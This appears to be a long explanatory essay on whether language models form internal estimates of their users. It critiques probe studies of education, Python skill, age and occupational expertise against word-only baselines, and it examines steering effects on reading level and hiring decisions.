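Garg doesn't report how accurate the probes were when moved from one chatbot's text to the other's, which would have been the more revealing comparison. If a probe for age stayed at 0.95 while the word-only classifier fell to 0.88, that would be some evidence that the probe detects more than wording. The closest test in the 2024 study used comments from 3,044 Reddit users. Without retraining, the gender reading probe averaged 85% accuracy across men and women, and the control probe averaged 70%. Neither study measured how well a word-only classifier trained on the same role-played conversations would do on those comments, so it is unclear whether 85% is impressive.

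### What the floor leaves open

If Llama-2-Chat formed an excellent estimate of each user's education, a probe that read this estimate would score in the high nineties on these conversations. A probe could also score that high if the model only carried traces of the user's vocabulary to the last token. The published accuracies fit both cases, so they can't show whether the model has a user model. Garg draws the same conclusion and suggests testing on data whose wording doesn't cue the attribute.

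Smaller training sets might also separate the two cases. A word-only classifier has to learn the value of each fragment from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends heavily on how many it has. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Chen and colleagues' probes roughly levelled off after 300 to 500 conversations per class. If an education probe did well with 30 conversations per class and the word-only classifier did badly, the model would at least have organised the relevant words into a form that a probe can read more easily.

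This comparison doesn't affect the steering results. A word-only classifier has weights for pieces of text and no vector to add to the activations, so it can't explain why adding the control probes' vectors changed the answers to all 30 education questions. The control probe for education has the lowest U in the table but one of the two best steering records among the eight probes. Evidently, a direction can influence the model's answers even when its probe does poorly against the floor.

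Chen and colleagues' argument that rising probe accuracy with depth suggests inference is weaker. If later layers inferred something about education that isn't evident from the words, probe accuracy could eventually exceed that of a word-only classifier. In the best layer it reached 0.96, about the same as the word-only classifier.

The rise could come from attention bringing in the user's words. This mixing can be strong. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that a token's own input contributed a median of only 14.4% to its state at the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. But the education probes' failure to pass the floor isn't strong evidence against inference either, because the floor was only three points below perfect accuracy and left them little room to do better.

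Comparing layers can support the narrower claim that the information a probe uses is not in the current token alone. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer, and a probe on the embedding layer did far worse than one that used all layers. This comparison doesn't show whether the later layers computed the information or collected it from the wording of earlier tokens.

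### Probes that clear their floor

Some published probes beat a word-only classifier by a much wider margin than the education probes do. Garg applied the same method to Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes for whether a statement is true. But on one of their datasets, made up of statements that one number is larger than another, the word-only classifier was right 99% of the time. A statement that starts with a high number, such as "Ninety-one is larger than sixty-two," is likely to be true.

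The shortcut gives reversed answers for statements that one number is smaller than another. A word-only classifier trained on the "larger" statements got every "smaller" statement wrong. The published probe for Llama-2-13B, trained and tested the same way, was right only 7% of the time, so the direction it learned behaved much like the word-only classifier. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version was right 55% of the time.

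Training on both number datasets together makes the shortcut useless, because the same words appear with opposite labels. Garg tested the result on statements about Spanish–English translations. The word-only classifier was right 49% of the time, which is chance, and the published probes for both models were right 97% of the time. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.94. Wording learned from the number datasets doesn't help classify statements about translations, so the probes must be detecting something that true statements on both subjects share.

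In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for what a user's request requires, such as whether an AI agent must look something up. They used 220 deceptive queries, whose misleading words make the task harder for a text-based classifier. One query describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the answer is already in the query. On these deceptive queries, the probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

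On ordinary queries, Choo and colleagues' probes also classified requests much more accurately than the models did when asked. Llama-2-Chat scored 60% when asked directly about the user's education, but this is therefore weak evidence against the education probes, since models often answer inaccurately about information that a probe can read from their activations.

How well a classifier can predict a property from words alone depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, words alone gave AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak attempts, which have distinctive vocabularies. For sentiment they gave 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations, because sentiment can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad". Performance also depends on the test data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic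 conversations did significantly worse than an activation probe on separate evaluation sets. Stated credentials are probably closer to toxicity than to sentiment, since job titles are very distinctive words.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Before Chen and colleagues' study, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a random-label test for whether a probe succeeds by memorising words. (Their control tasks are unrelated to Chen and colleagues' control probes.) They studied ELMo, an older language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

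Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did almost as well with the control task's meaningless labels, and even the linear probe memorised a great deal.

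Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes on that layer rely on it. Accuracy by layer, which Chen and colleagues plotted, reflects both how well a layer represents a property and how easily a probe can recognise words in it.

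Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested the method was selective. The paper questions the assumption that any success on random labels must come from the probe itself.

Control tasks wouldn't show whether the education probes detect anything beyond the words. They test whether a probe could have memorised arbitrary labels, but the words in the role-played conversations predict education even in conversations the classifier wasn't trained on, so a highly selective probe could still get its whole score from them.

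A control has to match the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. For education, the suspected shortcut is wording, so the control is a classifier that sees only the words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies the same principle to position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into a model. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

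Subtracting the word-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can hide what the activations add, a flaw that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) set out to fix in *Conditional probing*. Suppose the word-only classifier gets 97 of 100 conversations right, and the probe gets 96 right, including the three that the classifier got wrong. The difference is −1, which suggests that the activations add nothing, even though they let the probe get those three right.

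Conditional probing trains one classifier on the baseline B together with the activations H, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations:

gain = accuracy([B; H]) − accuracy([B; 0])

In the imaginary case, the gain could reach three points. In practice, simple subtraction suggested that the language model RoBERTa loses information about parts of speech in its later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the word embeddings instead, they found that only the information already in the embeddings fades, while what the model had added from context persists. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or named entities.

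A small gain can mean that the activations add little or that the input contains little to find, and conditional probing alone doesn't show which. Garg demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data became noisier, the conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom, or the largest gain the input allowed, shrank by the same proportion, so the probe still recovered 0.95 of it. The same could happen when a researcher moves from long role-played conversations to real users' one-line questions, which contain little evidence of education.

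Garg also shows that, with ideal classifiers and unlimited data, U can understate what activations add to the baseline but can't overstate it. So the conditional gain for education could be positive even though U is negative. Garg reports conditional probing for the simulated studies and for a model of the board game Othello, but not for the user attributes.

This test would take little effort. The baseline classifier has to use the words of the whole conversation, because the reading probe's token is always "is", so its embedding is the same for every user. A baseline accuracy of 0.9678 on 900 conversations leaves 29 errors. If adding the activations corrected 15 of them and introduced no new ones, the improvement would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

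The conversations that the word classifier gets wrong and the probe gets right would then be worth reading one by one. A classifier that adds up word weights may label a user as educated because they write about their daughter's college degree. If the probe avoided mistakes of this kind, the activations would be distinguishing the user from other people mentioned in the conversation, which a user model has to do.

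## A probe for Python skill that failed in longer chats

Chen and colleagues told their chatbots that a user might mention a diploma or degree, which helped make education easy to predict from words alone. A small project posted on LessWrong by January 2026 tried to avoid this by training probes to distinguish expert from novice Python programmers on prompts that were supposed to leave out any mention of experience. The model would then have to infer skill from how the user asked.

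This is a one-person project with a few hundred generated prompts, and several of its findings rest on one or two chats. The probe did well on single prompts but was inaccurate in longer conversations. A check on a credential cue could fail in the same way if the user states the credential in one message and asks the question in another.

### Four hundred prompts

ChatGPT wrote 50 Python tasks, such as "Off-by-one loop misses element". For each task it wrote four prompts, two as an expert and two as a novice, following a template that ruled out self-descriptions and any mention of experience or difficulty. Repeating the process raised the total from 200 to 400 prompts. The author used 70% of them for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

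Each task had equal numbers of expert and novice prompts, so the topic alone couldn't reveal the label, but the wording could. An expert might ask about a "boundary condition", while a novice might write that the loop "skips the last one". Such differences are reasonable evidence of skill, but here they reflect how ChatGPT imitates expert and novice writing.

The probes read the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 42 layers. At layer 16, the probe's test accuracy was 0.883, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.94 based on about 80 test prompts.

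In a separate comparison, the probe classified all 20 prompts correctly, while the model got 16 right when asked directly. A probe with 88.3% accuracy would get all 20 right only about 8% of the time, so those prompts may have been unusually easy. The four-prompt difference is also too small to show that the probe is more accurate than asking the model.

### Warning signs on single prompts

The probes were already very accurate in the earliest layers. One round of attention can bring information about the prompt's wording to the token that the probe reads, but it allows little computation for working out how skilled the user is. The author suspected that the probes had picked up prompt length or words that ChatGPT favoured in one class. The project had no word-only classifier to test this.

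The layer-16 probe also scored bare punctuation as expert with complete confidence. A logistic probe's output doesn't show whether an input is unlike its training data. Any activation far enough on the expert side of the decision boundary gets a probability near 1. If w·h + b is 10, the probability is 0.99995, whether the input is a subtle question about memory management or a row of commas.

A probe can do well on its original test set and still fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe trained on short inputs missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those placed in very long inputs.

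The punctuation result could also reflect a default. A later post, *What gives you away*, describes a gender probe that gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to about 0.5. The first phrase raised the score w·h + b from 2.75 to 5.5, and the second lowered it by the same amount, to 0. The change in the score was therefore more informative than its level. A commenter asked whether the default belonged to the probe or the model, and the post's author ran further tests that didn't settle the question.

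### Inspecting the probe's weights

Researchers can compare a linear probe's weight vector w with another vector u whose meaning they partly understand. The usual measure is cosine similarity, w·u / (|w||u|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The author first compared the probe's weights with Gemma-2's token vectors, which the model uses both to embed input tokens and to predict the next token. A close match in an early layer therefore suggests that the probe detects a particular word, while a close match in a late layer suggests that the probe's direction makes the model more likely to output that word. At layer 0, the probe best matched "strategy" or similar tokens, with a similarity of 0.146. At layer 40, the highest similarity was 0.076, and the matching tokens had no obvious pattern.

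A random direction would match token vectors about as well as the layer-40 probe does, though the author thought the probe might have learned something deeper than recognising tokens. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. Among 256,000 random directions, roughly one for each token in the vocabulary, the highest similarity would be around 0.075. The layer-40 probe's best match is no higher than that, but this is only a rough benchmark because real token vectors aren't random.

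The second comparison used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, chosen from thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The probe's closest features were:

| Layer | Expert direction | Novice direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the articles "a" and "an" | emotional expression or personal reflection |
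| 20 | chemical and material processes | technical programming terms |
| 40 | technical terms in programming and data manipulation | programming keywords and structures |

The author concluded that the probe picked out technical features more clearly in later layers. But at layer 40 the closest features in both directions concern programming, the topic of every prompt, and at layer 20 the technical terms are on the novice side. The strongest match reported, 0.214 at layer 40, is also modest, since the feature accounts for 0.214², or less than 5%, of the probe vector's squared length.

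A match doesn't show that the probe relies on a feature, either. The chemistry feature may never be active on a Python prompt, and so contribute nothing to the score. Features that do contribute can still be hard to judge from their labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an attempt to improve probes built on such features by having the model o1 rank the features by relevance. Cutting eight features to one raised AUC on changed data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another, but the paper concludes that spurious features were not the main reason its probes failed to generalise.

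Changing the input is a more direct test. *What gives you away* used 520 pairs of messages that differed by one edit. More complex grammar moved the education probe about as much as an explicit statement about the user did, while expanding contractions had almost no effect. The same test would suit the Python probe. If tidying a novice's grammar without changing the technical content made the probe classify the user as an expert, the probe would be measuring writing style.

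### Conflicting signs in longer chats

For longer chats, the author switched to Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version trained to follow instructions, but kept using the probes from the base model, which Google trained only to continue text.

In one chat, the probe scored the user as a novice after the first message and, with full confidence, as an expert after the second. In another experiment, the user sent four messages that the probe had ranked as increasingly expert when it scored each one separately. The author asked the model to classify the user after each message, and it always answered "novice". When allowed to answer freely, the model ended by describing the user as moving away from being a novice but still classified them as one.

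These results come from different chats, so they are weaker evidence of a conflict than they appear. The author didn't run the probe during the four-message chat because it had already proved inaccurate in conversations. But the same probe had ranked the four messages, so if it responds to punctuation rather than skill, they may not have shown much expertise, and "novice" may have been a reasonable answer. If the earlier questions and replies stayed in the chat, the first "novice" could also have made the model more likely to repeat it.

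*Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that language models report their impressions inconsistently when asked, while probes read them more consistently. The Python results on single prompts somewhat ease this concern, because a model that always answered "novice" would have got only about 10 of 20 right on a balanced set, not 16.

The author also used steering to try to change how the model treated the user. An opening message told the model to treat the user as a beginner. The user then asked for help with one of two ways to speed up matrix multiplication, either tiling or the harder vectorised memory access. The model's choice could vary with the user's apparent skill, since it had discussed different methods after beginner and expert openings. At layer 16, the author added the probe's weight vector to the last token's activation, at strengths from 10 to 310. The answers became less wordy,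 but the model never chose the harder method. At 310 it still recommended tiling as "a bit more approachable for beginners".

### What could explain the failure

The opening message alone may explain the steering result. It told the model to treat the user as a beginner for the rest of the conversation. A model can follow that instruction whatever it has inferred about the user's skill, so steering along even a perfect expertise direction might not cancel its effect. A novice-sounding question would have been a better opening.

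A bad probe would explain both the failed steering and the sudden switch to "expert". The probe might have learned ChatGPT's habits, or it might have learned something useful that doesn't carry over to conversations. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found the second problem in probes that detect whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They trained the probes on single prompts and tested them on conversations. In three of four models, AUC in the middle and late layers fell to between 0.20 and 0.55, so some probes tended to rank the cases backwards.

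Kamiński and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same chat model, so the change from prompts to conversations was enough to make it fail. New probes trained on conversations reached an AUC of about 0.93, but a word-only classifier reached 0.91 and did about as well as the probes when compared within the same turn. Retraining the Python probe on conversations might therefore restore its accuracy without showing that it detects an internal model of the user.

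The switch from the base model to the chat model could have worsened the probe's failure. A chat model's input includes formatting tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, and the ordinary text given to the base model contained few or none of these. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites evidence that combining a chat model's activations at only these tokens with the base model's activations everywhere else recovers much of the chat model's output. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) suggests that unfamiliar formatting tokens may also explain why some steering vectors transferred poorly between two Gemma-2 models.

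Still, a direction can keep working when moved between base and chat models. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), a conciseness vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 9B also shortened the base version's answers. That transfer was from chat to base, the reverse of the one here, but it makes the mismatch less convincing as the whole explanation.

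The most interesting possibility is that the model stored a "novice" estimate at earlier tokens and kept using it. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw from that token, and the value is what they receive. The model keeps these keys and values as the conversation continues. Steering the last token leaves those of the opening message unchanged, so later tokens can still retrieve the old estimate. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers models by editing the stored keys and values instead of the current activation.

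The effect of a given steering strength also depends on which tokens are steered. For Gemma, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 50 when steering only the last prompt token, but 5 when steering all prompt tokens. Even a strength of 310 could have changed the activations only slightly if the Python probe's weight vector was short.

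The Python author may also have steered at the wrong layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how one model represented its partner's expertise in synthetic research-planning dialogues. Expertise was easiest to read in early layers, but inserting the difference between expertise levels there barely changed a readout near the end of the network. When the difference was inserted past the midpoint, it carried through to that readout almost completely. Layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B comes before the midpoint, so expertise may have been readable there but not yet in use.

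Earlier information can still affect a conversation after the user replaces it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested this by masking the original mention of a value the user had later updated. Four turns after the update, the old mention still had a substantial effect in all eight models, and four of them depended on it more than on the new one.

There is less evidence for judgments about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked written profiles of two simulated users over eight rounds and found no case where a model retracted an inference because a later message contradicted it. One profile still included "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. But the models had instructions to retain earlier attributes, and a written profile is not the same as a judgment stored in activations.

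The direction may also change meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. After a conversation in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, the probes still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the assistant's consciousness they scored factual answers as non-factual and vice versa. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points.

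A bad probe and the opening instruction can explain most of the Python project's results, so the project provides little evidence that the model forms a lasting judgment of the user's skill. The author proposed retraining the probe on conversations and on the chat model itself, which would remove two of the problems. Researchers could then test the probe separately on later turns, as *Don't Ask* (2026) did for probes of models' own states, such as interest and focus. On turns 2 to 10, those probes still separated the two extremes of each state in all 32 combinations of model and state, although the separation for interest and impulsivity was smaller than on the first turn.

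### When the user changes mid-conversation

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It* tested persistence more directly, using age instead of skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 conversations in which a user from one age group sent the first two messages and a user from another sent the next three. In half of them, someone announced the change, for example when a child went to bed and his mother took over the computer. In the other half, nobody announced it, so a message about a pirate teddy bear might be followed by a request for an office memo.

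The author added one turn at a time until the layer-20 probe identified the new user's age group. The probe switched almost immediately when there was an announcement, but otherwise took an average of zero to two more turns, depending on the new age group.

The quick switching could come from a user model that updates quickly or from a probe that only detects words in the latest message. The method records the first correct reading, whether or not later readings stay correct. The project also reports that the probe recognised new adolescent users fastest, which could be an artefact of combining childish and adult words. This may have happened in one unannounced change from child to adult, where the probe still read "adolescent" after the adult's second message.

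The commenter's objection about leakage matters more here than it did for accuracy when the user stayed the same. The author trained the probes at the end of "I think the age of this user is". If that sentence also follows each turn in the switching test, it prompts the model to estimate the current user's age at that point. A quick switch would then show that the model can update when prompted, but it might still use its earlier estimate when answering the new user's question. The commenter also suspected leakage from the topic and asked for results on unfamiliar conversations. The switching conversations came from a different chatbot than the training data, which reduces this concern a little, but topics such as dinosaurs and office memos are still strong cues to the user's age.

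The age project doesn't show whether the model's stated answers would have changed as quickly, because the author asked for the user's age only in conversations with a single user. In those conversations, the Llama model usually answered "child" even when the user was an adult, so the answer can't have been left over from an earlier user. A fixed answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that an earlier judgment has persisted, unless the model answers correctly when given the same cues without the earlier messages.

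### What the last token can miss

Suppose a user writes "I am a cardiologist" in the first message and asks about the heart drug in the fifth. A probe on the last token of the fifth message can detect the user's profession only if attention has carried that information to the token by the layer being probed. In *What gives you away*, the effect of an edit was concentrated at the edited words in early layers and reached the last token in later ones. For explicit statements about the user, this shift typically happened around layer 16 of 28.

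Some information may reach the last token only when the model uses it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that a model's representation of its current task persisted across tokens, but representations that could transfer the task to a new context formed only at certain tokens. If expertise works similarly, the probe could score low at the end of the question even if the model retrieves the credential while writing its answer.

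The experimenter could apply a probe after the first message, after the question and at several points in the answer, having tested it at each of those positions. If the probe's score is high after the first message but low after the question, the experimenter could block later tokens from attending to the first message to see whether the answer still depends on it. This would remove access to both the words "I am a cardiologist" and any judgment of the user's expertise stored there, so a changed answer wouldn't show which of the two the model had used.

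## An expertise direction tested with stated occupations

The education and Python probes were both trained on text that chatbots wrote in character, so both could have picked up the chatbots' habits. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction from handwritten sentences that mention no occupation. They then tested whether the direction responds when a user states an occupation, which is close to testing a credential cue.

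The expert sentences resemble "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice sentences resemble "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". For each sentence, Fuentes and Mueller averaged the activations of all its tokens at one middle layer. Subtracting the novice average from the expert average gave a vector e, the same kind of difference-in-means direction as in the pharmacist example. The expertise score of a prompt is

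E = h · e / |e|

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, usually a full stop. Full stops may have quite different scores from whole sentences, so the midpoint between the expert and novice sentences can't serve as a dividing line. Only differences between prompts that end in the same way are informative.

The study covered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common US occupations, 25 each from the perspective of people with 0, 2, 10 and 20 years of experience. GPT-5 was told not to use phrases such as "as a carpenter", so only the subject matter indicates the occupation. For example, a new developer asks how to resolve merge conflicts, while a veteran asks how to retire internal tools.

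### The same occupation in both roles

In the central test, each question ends with "For reference, I am a [profession]". The profession is either the one the question belongs to or one of three drawn at random from other fields. The matching profession gave the higher average score for nearly all professions.

Comparing relevant with irrelevant occupations controls for wording much better than comparing experts with novices. "In depth for years" always marks an expert and "just starting" always marks a novice, so a classifier that used only the words could separate experts from novices almost perfectly. But "I am a developer" can be the relevant occupation after a question about merge conflicts and the irrelevant one after a question about roof joists.

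The control works only if the irrelevant occupations come from the same list of 20 as the relevant ones. Fuentes and Mueller imply this by describing how they grouped the occupations by field and sampled from outside the relevant field, but they don't state it. If the irrelevant occupations came from a separate list, "developer" would always be relevant, and its higher score could be due to the word itself rather than its relevance.

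Invented scores for two occupations show how the control works:

| Question about | Words only: "developer" | Words only: "carpenter" | Match: "developer" | Match: "carpenter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Roof joists | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

In the "words only" columns, "developer" adds 2 points regardless of the question, and the software question adds 1 point for either occupation. Relevant pairs average (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5, and irrelevant pairs average (7 + 8) / 2 = 7.5, so the effects of the individual words cancel out. In the "match" columns, relevant pairs still average 7.5, but irrelevant pairs average 5.5. This difference is possible only if the score depends on the combination of question and occupation.

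With real data the cancellation would be only approximate, because random draws use some occupations more often than others. A score that added a fixed amount for each word would still favor some occupations and penalize others. For example, carpenters in the "words only" columns score lower than developers even on roof joists. A typical set of 20 occupations would include many such cases, but Fuentes and Mueller found few.

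Garg's word-only classifier could do so well on the education conversations because they had no comparable control. In the occupation test, a classifier that adds up word weights should be near chance at telling relevant occupations from irrelevant ones.

### Competence or a good match

The score may still track how well the occupation fits the question, rather than competence. A developer who asks about merge conflicts is probably more competent than a carpenter who does, but it is also less surprising for a developer to ask. The score comes from the full stop immediately after the occupation, where the activation could easily reflect that surprise. A text classifier could also detect the match if it considered pairs of words, such as "developer" and "codebase", instead of adding up single words.

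Fuentes and Mueller's method of building the direction is some evidence against this reading. The expert and novice sentences name no subject, so the direction could not have learned which jobs go with which topics. It also generalised from "I've studied this topic" to "I am a developer" without shared vocabulary, as a representation of expertise should.

The occupation test doesn't control for how well the stated occupation matches the question. Comparing college graduates with people who never attended college does, because "college graduate" doesn't fit one occupation's questions better than another's. Graduates scored higher in two of the three models, but not in Gemma-2-2B. Adults also scored higher than children, though this could reflect how surprising it is for a child to ask about software architecture. Unlike the occupation test, neither comparison controls for wording, since "graduate"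 always goes with more education and "child" always goes with less.

Prompts that separate competence from topic would provide a more decisive test. "I'm an apprentice carpenter" and "I'm a master carpenter" both fit a question about roof joists, so a difference between their results couldn't come from the match between occupation and topic alone. "My brother is a carpenter" also names a fitting occupation, but not the user's, as the patient's "My cardiologist put me on this" does.

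### Steering the reading level

Fuentes and Mueller next tested whether the direction affects the models' answers. They expected a model that took the user for an expert to write more complex text, which they measured with the average of two readability formulas, L = (FKGL + DCRS) / 2:

FKGL = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

DCRS = 0.1579 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.0496 × words per sentence

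An answer with 20 words per sentence, 1.6 syllables per word and 25% unfamiliar words has an FKGL of 11.1 and a DCRS of 4.9, so L is 8.0. To check the measure, Fuentes and Mueller scored articles that professionals had rewritten for English learners. The average scores were 8.8 for elementary versions, 10.0 for intermediate and 10.7 for advanced.

Adding the expertise vector raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered their reading level. The size of the change varied with the occupation. This is the same kind of evidence as Chen and colleagues' 30 correct matches out of 30, but with a simpler measure of the answers.

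The size of the push is easier to judge here than in the education study. Fuentes and Mueller steered with αe without scaling e to length 1, and |e| is the average difference in score between the expert and novice sentences. They used α = 5 to raise the reading level, so the push was five times that difference. For Gemma-2-9B, they used α = −10 to lower it. An ordinary self-description is unlikely to move the score nearly that far.

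They also chose these strengths partly by reading level on the beginner-level questions, while limiting perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is). This could make the effect look somewhat larger than it would on new questions.

Longer words and sentences don't necessarily mean that the model takes the user for an expert, because a vector for formality might raise the reading level just as well. One published example fits an expertise direction. With negative steering, Llama-3-8B began its answer to a developer by explaining what a pull request is, which suits a novice. Another example doesn't fit, because Gemma-2-2B also gave a developer novice-level advice under positive steering, suggesting that they learn fundamental programming concepts before reading other people's code.

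### Hiring decisions and the tendency to say yes

In a second task, the models had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether to hire a candidate for an IT position. Fuentes and Mueller adapted the task from Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). It used 111 résumés, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman.

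Besides the expertise vector, Fuentes and Mueller tested a hiring vector built from pairs of résumés, one from the advertised field and one from a different field. The table gives the percentage of candidates that each model would hire.

| Model | Vector | Positive steering | No steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Expertise | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hiring | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
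| Gemma-2-9B | Expertise | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hiring | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Expertise | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hiring | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

Steering with the expertise vector shifted Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate by about 25 percentage points in each direction. In Gemma-2-9B, positive steering had no effect on the hiring rate, although there was room for it to rise. Llama-3-8B already accepted nearly everyone, so only negative steering could make much difference.

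These results show that the direction can affect decisions about a job candidate's competence, but the user is the person asking for the hiring decision, not the candidate. Fuentes and Mueller take the result as evidence that the direction represents expertise in general, which may be right. That generality would be a drawback for a credential check, which has to distinguish the user's expertise from that of other people in the conversation.

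The vector may also make "Yes" more likely. People who say they have studied a topic for years sound more confident and positive than people who are just starting, so e probably contains some of that difference. Adding e just before a yes-or-no answer could therefore increase hiring without changing any estimate of the candidate. The problem is worse for the hiring vector, because Fuentes and Mueller chose its layer and token position to maximise the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" on 20 IT prompts.

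Asking the model whether to reject the candidate would help separate the two explanations. A vector for competence should then produce more "No" answers, while a vector for agreement should still produce more "Yes" answers.

Studies of whether models can detect vectors added to their activations have included a related control. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), adding such vectors to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) largely replicated this on two open models, but found many more "yes" answers to absurd questions closer to the original topic.

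The choice of control questions also matters because a model's answers are easier to shift when it is uncertain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers and by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong. Gemma-2-2B accepted about half of the candidates, so a suitable control would be unrelated questions on which it is equally undecided.

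Fuentes and Mueller report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Even that comparison might be too easy to pass. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested a vector intended to make a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense. The vector produced 54% of their reference effect, compared with 18% for a random vector. But three other vectors of the same length, built from the same task or a different one, produced 61% to 67%. In a Llama model that translated words into Spanish, only the intended vector worked well.

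### Llama's rejected candidates

If expertise guided the hiring decisions, accepted candidates should have higher expertise scores than rejected ones. They did in both Gemma models, by a small margin (35.07 against 34.84 in Gemma-2-2B). In Llama-3-8B, accepted candidates scored lower than rejected ones (0.16 against 0.17), even though subtracting the same vector cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

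Fuentes and Mueller explain this by suggesting that Llama-3-8B relies more on other attributes, such as adaptability and teamwork. They built vectors for several of these and found that accepted candidates scored slightly higher on adaptability and collaboration. However, negative steering lowered the hiring rate only to 85.4% with the collaboration vector and 88.5% with the adaptability vector. Unless those vectors were much shorter than the expertise vector, the expertise vector had a much larger effect, even though rejected candidates scored higher on it.

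The reversal may well be an accident. Llama-3-8B rejected only 21 of the 444 prompts, about equally often for each of the four kinds of name, so the difference of 0.01 may be based on as few as six résumés. Even if the reversal is an accident, the model's natural differences in score don't predict its decisions, while a large push changes them.

Most of the other vectors point in similar directions, and in the Gemma models accepted candidates scored higher on nearly all of them, including creativity and diversity. These vectors may share a component such as a generally favourable self-description. However, accepted candidates scored slightly lower on the "experience" vector in all three models, even though a résumé mostly describes experience. A vector's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures.

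This can also happen with a vector built from correct and incorrect answers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested one on Gemma-3-4B and found that it favored whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability, which was correct on some questions and wrong on others.

### Race, gender and income

Fuentes and Mueller were mainly interested in bias. They replaced the occupation with a description such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income", or gave both, and compared the expertise score with the reading level of the answers. Race, gender and income shouldn't affect an estimate of someone's expertise once their profession and education are known.

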